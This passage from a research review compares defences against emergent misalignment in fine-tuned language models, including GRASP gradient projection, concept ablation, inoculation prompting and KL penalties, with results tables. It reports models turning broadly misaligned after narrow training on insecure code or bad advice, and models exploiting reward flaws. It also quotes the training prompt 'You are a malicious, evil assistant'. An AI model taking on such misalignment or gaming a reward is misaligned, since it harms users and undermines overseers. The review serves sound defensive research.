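2. For each adapted matrix, keep the directions u and v of the largest term and discard the rest of the update.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data, replacing each gradient G with G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ.

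The third step keeps uᵀWv at its original value during training. Suppose u and v pick out the top-left entry of W, which is 2, and normal fine-tuning would raise it to 7. GRASP keeps it at 2 and lets the other entries change. Erasing the direction u from the matrix's output would also remove the 2, along with anything useful the pretrained model did with that direction.

The protection is exact only for plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, which makes the protection approximate. In a check on 196 matrices, the forbidden direction's share of the update was still 49 times smaller on average than after normal fine-tuning.

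### Three assumptions and two theorems

The theory splits each example's gradient into a part that teaches the trait and a part that teaches the task. It makes three assumptions:

- The trait is coherent. Its part of the gradient is αᵢu_S v_Sᵀ, with the same two directions in every example and only the positive strength αᵢ varying.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient has size m, spread about equally over r directions, and the variation between examples averages out.
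- The trait is surprising. Its average strength ᾱ is much larger than m, and also much larger than the noise left after averaging over the examples.

The first theorem states that the largest term of ΔW then points approximately along the trait's directions. Apart from noise, the overlap is at least

1 − 2m / (ᾱ√r).

If the trait is twice as strong as the task and the task has 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.8. With 100 directions, it is at least 0.9. More data reduces the noise but not this first error.

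The second theorem states that the projection removes nearly all of the trait from later gradients and at most about 1/√r of the task, which is a fifth for 25 directions. A more general version allows the trait to have several directions. It also relaxes the third assumption by requiring each trait direction to stand out only from the strongest single task direction, not from the whole task.

Both theorems treat the trait's directions as fixed, but a network can find new ones as training continues.

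### Results on code, medicine and politics

The first test used the insecure-code data and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, with and without incoherent answers, and the share of vulnerable programs on new coding requests. A high share of vulnerable programs is good here, because writing vulnerable code is the task. For the original model, that share was 39.9%.

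| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
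| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP with three passes removed the misalignment and kept 97% of the task performance gained from normal fine-tuning. This suggests that the removed directions did not carry the task, since removing them would otherwise have sharply reduced the share of vulnerable code. The labelled direction worked for one pass, but the misalignment returned in the second, presumably along other directions. GRASP's advantage over concept ablation in task performance depends on the third pass, because after two passes it scored between the two ablation methods.

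The other two tests used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. One data set had 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice. The other had 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. For the medical data, the task score measures how well answers to medical questions match the style of the training data. For the finance data, it measures the financial substance of the advice. The political score runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right) on topics such as immigration and gun control. The ablation methods in this table use directions from the LoRA update instead of labelled directions.

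| Method | Medical: misaligned elsewhere | Medical: task (0–5) | Finance: political score | Finance: task (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | not given | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Normal fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ablation after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

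On the medical data, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from about 20 out of 800 to about four without lowering the task score, although these counts are small. Ablation after training reduced misalignment slightly more, but it halved the task score and made the model refuse 65 of the 800 questions.

GRASP also removed more than half of the political drift. But the finance test is a poor test of whether a method preserves task performance, because fine-tuning made the advice worse. The original model beat every fine-tuned model on both measures, so it would have been best not to fine-tune on these posts.

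### Is the unwanted trait the more surprising part?

Inputs and labels alone cannot show which feature is unstable, so GRASP gets that information from the pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of code, little of it written by saboteurs. If the model already gives the trait a probability p, the logistic loss pushes up the trait's log-odds with a gradient of size 1 − p. This is 0.99 when p is 1%, 0.2 when it is 80% and 0.01 when it is 99%.

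A trait that was already common in pretraining therefore has little effect on the update. If it appeared 99% of the time, fine-tuning can add little, and the problem is a bias inherited from the source model, which GRASP is designed not to remove. A rate of 80% is worse, because fine-tuning can make the trait nearly universal while the task may still dominate the update. GRASP would then remove part of the task and leave the trait. Political slant is probably more common in financial posts than sabotage is in code, which may be one reason why GRASP removed only part of the political drift.

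A pretrained model's behaviour only roughly predicts how it will behave after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored answers to the same questions from pretrained models and from models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.3, so the pretrained scores explain roughly a tenth of the variance between questions in the fine-tuned scores.

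A new task can also be surprising. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, built an algebra task in which the operators swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. The pretrained model gives the usual meanings high probability, and one simple change runs through all the examples. Such a task fits GRASP's description of a trait better than its description of a task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test a task like this, and they chose data sets where their assumptions plausibly held.

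Indirect evidence suggests that the strongest shared change can encode the task's subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activations on unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". Removing such differences made models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, so these differences seem to mix useful content with unwanted side effects.

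Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reply that their theorem does not apply when the surprise assumption fails. But the algorithm still removes the largest term, whatever it represents. They recommend inspecting the directions and checking for a gap between the first and second singular values. The first was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical model and 2.8 times in the finance model. A gap shows that one direction dominates, but someone still has to judge whether that direction is unwanted.

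They also cite the educational control as evidence that a trait has to be surprising to spread. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code and showed some misalignment when the prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. The original model showed none with that prompt. Training had apparently taught the trait but tied it to a context that the usual test leaves out.

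Nadaf measured the surprise more directly, as how far the first training step pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed the model further than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both. Ordinary chat data pushed it further than either, so a strong early push towards misalignment is not specific to malicious data.

Independent evidence on projecting gradients is also weaker than GRASP's own results. When Nadaf projected a persona subspace out of the weight gradient, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection. That subspace came from the model's activations and was largely unrelated to the directions that fine-tuning changes, so GRASP could still work. A test closer to GRASP blocked directions shared by the updates of several misaligned models, but lowered the rate only from 22.6% to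 20.9%.

Surprising tasks may carry less risk. In a synthetic experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread less from tasks that the model had learned poorly beforehand, though the comparison covers only six tasks.

### Removing a labelled concept during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which requires knowing the unwanted concept and where the model represents it. One version looks for candidate directions in the model's activations with principal component analysis, and the other with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many simpler features. Someone then decides which directions represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method replaces each activation h with h − (h·d)d, where d is the unwanted direction with length 1. The model cannot use that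 direction to fit the training data, so training is less likely to strengthen it.

On the insecure code, the version with principal components kept 83% of the task improvement and the other kept 88%. The cost can be much higher when the task is itself part of the concept. Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the activations throughout training on bad advice, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was meant to learn, with its task score falling from 0.902 to 0. (The same judge measured both, so the two results are not independent.)

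The timing matters too. Removing the subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting requires a description of the unwanted trait but no access to the model's internals. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out at test time. The models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects.

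The method reduces the same surprise that GRASP is designed to detect. If the sentence raises the probability of malicious behaviour from 1% to 90%, the training signal from each example (one minus that probability) falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training should change the model's general behaviour less. Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a model that a character called Alice speaks German and another, Bob, speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob continued to speak Spanish. Without the first stage, the same prompt did not stop German from spreading to Bob, which suggests that the prompt protects the model only if the model already associates it with the trait.

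In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same idea and tested it on a planted spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed the pattern. When they told the model during training that reviews about ambience have higher sentiment, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the method helps little if the user has not identified the spurious one.

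The prompt's wording can matter unexpectedly. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the trait. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often fail to do this, perhaps because the model refuses, and cannot bring out some traits at all. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that protection may fade with longer training.

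The method usually reduces task performance only slightly, but it can suppress a wanted trait along with the unwanted one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a case in which inoculating against playfulness made a model learn less empathy. It also cites evidence that misalignment can return under harmless prompts that resemble the training prompt, so testing with ordinary prompts may miss it.

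Despite these problems, Anthropic has reported using the method on two of its own models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper reports that the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning when models learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

### Staying close to the pretrained model

A method that knows nothing about the trait can treat every departure from the pretrained model with suspicion. The usual way is to minimise

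L(θ) + λ D(θ, θ₀),

where L is the ordinary loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictions of the new model θ have moved from those of the original θ₀. Someone has to trust the original model, but nobody has to name a trait.

Kaczér and colleagues compared this penalty with other methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One alternative adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, much as inoculation does with words. Another mixes in 5% ordinary examples, choosing those that models known to be misaligned predict much worse than the original model does. The first two columns of results average over four harmful data sets, on code, law, medicine and security. The third averages over three versions of the algebra task with swapped operators, and the last is question answering in Faroese.

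| Method | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the trained domain | Swapped operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Naming the trait in the prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| Adding an "evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

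The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped operators in the algebra task. It did not impair learning in Faroese, a language rare in the model's training data, so novelty alone does not determine how much the penalty impairs learning. The difference may be that the Faroese answers are passages copied from a text, while the algebra task requires answers to which the original model assigns almost no probability.

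The selected examples had the best balance in these single runs, but choosing them requires knowing that misalignment is the danger and having misaligned models to compare. Using the "evil" direction requires similar knowledge, and it can fail badly outside supervised training. In a reinforcement-learning test on mathematics, it reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 66.0% or less.

*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the image-text model CLIP while pulling it towards a moving reference, a teacher whose weights are averaged over the whole course of training. The average gives extra weight to the beginning and end of training, so the teacher keeps some of the pretrained model without tying the fine-tuned model to the pretrained one. The paper reports consistent gains on shifted versions of ImageNet with three CLIP architectures, but these tests do not isolate a known unwanted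 pattern.

Their theory covers linear encoders and allows an exact comparison of the methods. Directions that do not occur in the fine-tuning images keep their pretrained weights even under normal fine-tuning, as in the linear account of inherited bias. Suppose grass does occur, with a weight of 0 in the pretrained model and 2 in the best fit to the new data. Normal fine-tuning raises the weight to 2. Distillation from the fixed pretrained model, with a penalty strength of 1, raises it only to 1, but also moves the weight on the animal's shape only halfway to its best value.

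TRACER removes this compromise. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that it converges to the best fit in every direction the fine-tuning images contain, which they consider an advantage because the model learns the task in full. The weight on grass therefore converges to 2, as it does in normal fine-tuning. If TRACER protects against a spurious correlation in the fine-tuning images themselves, the protection must come from stopping before convergence or from effects outside the linear theory.
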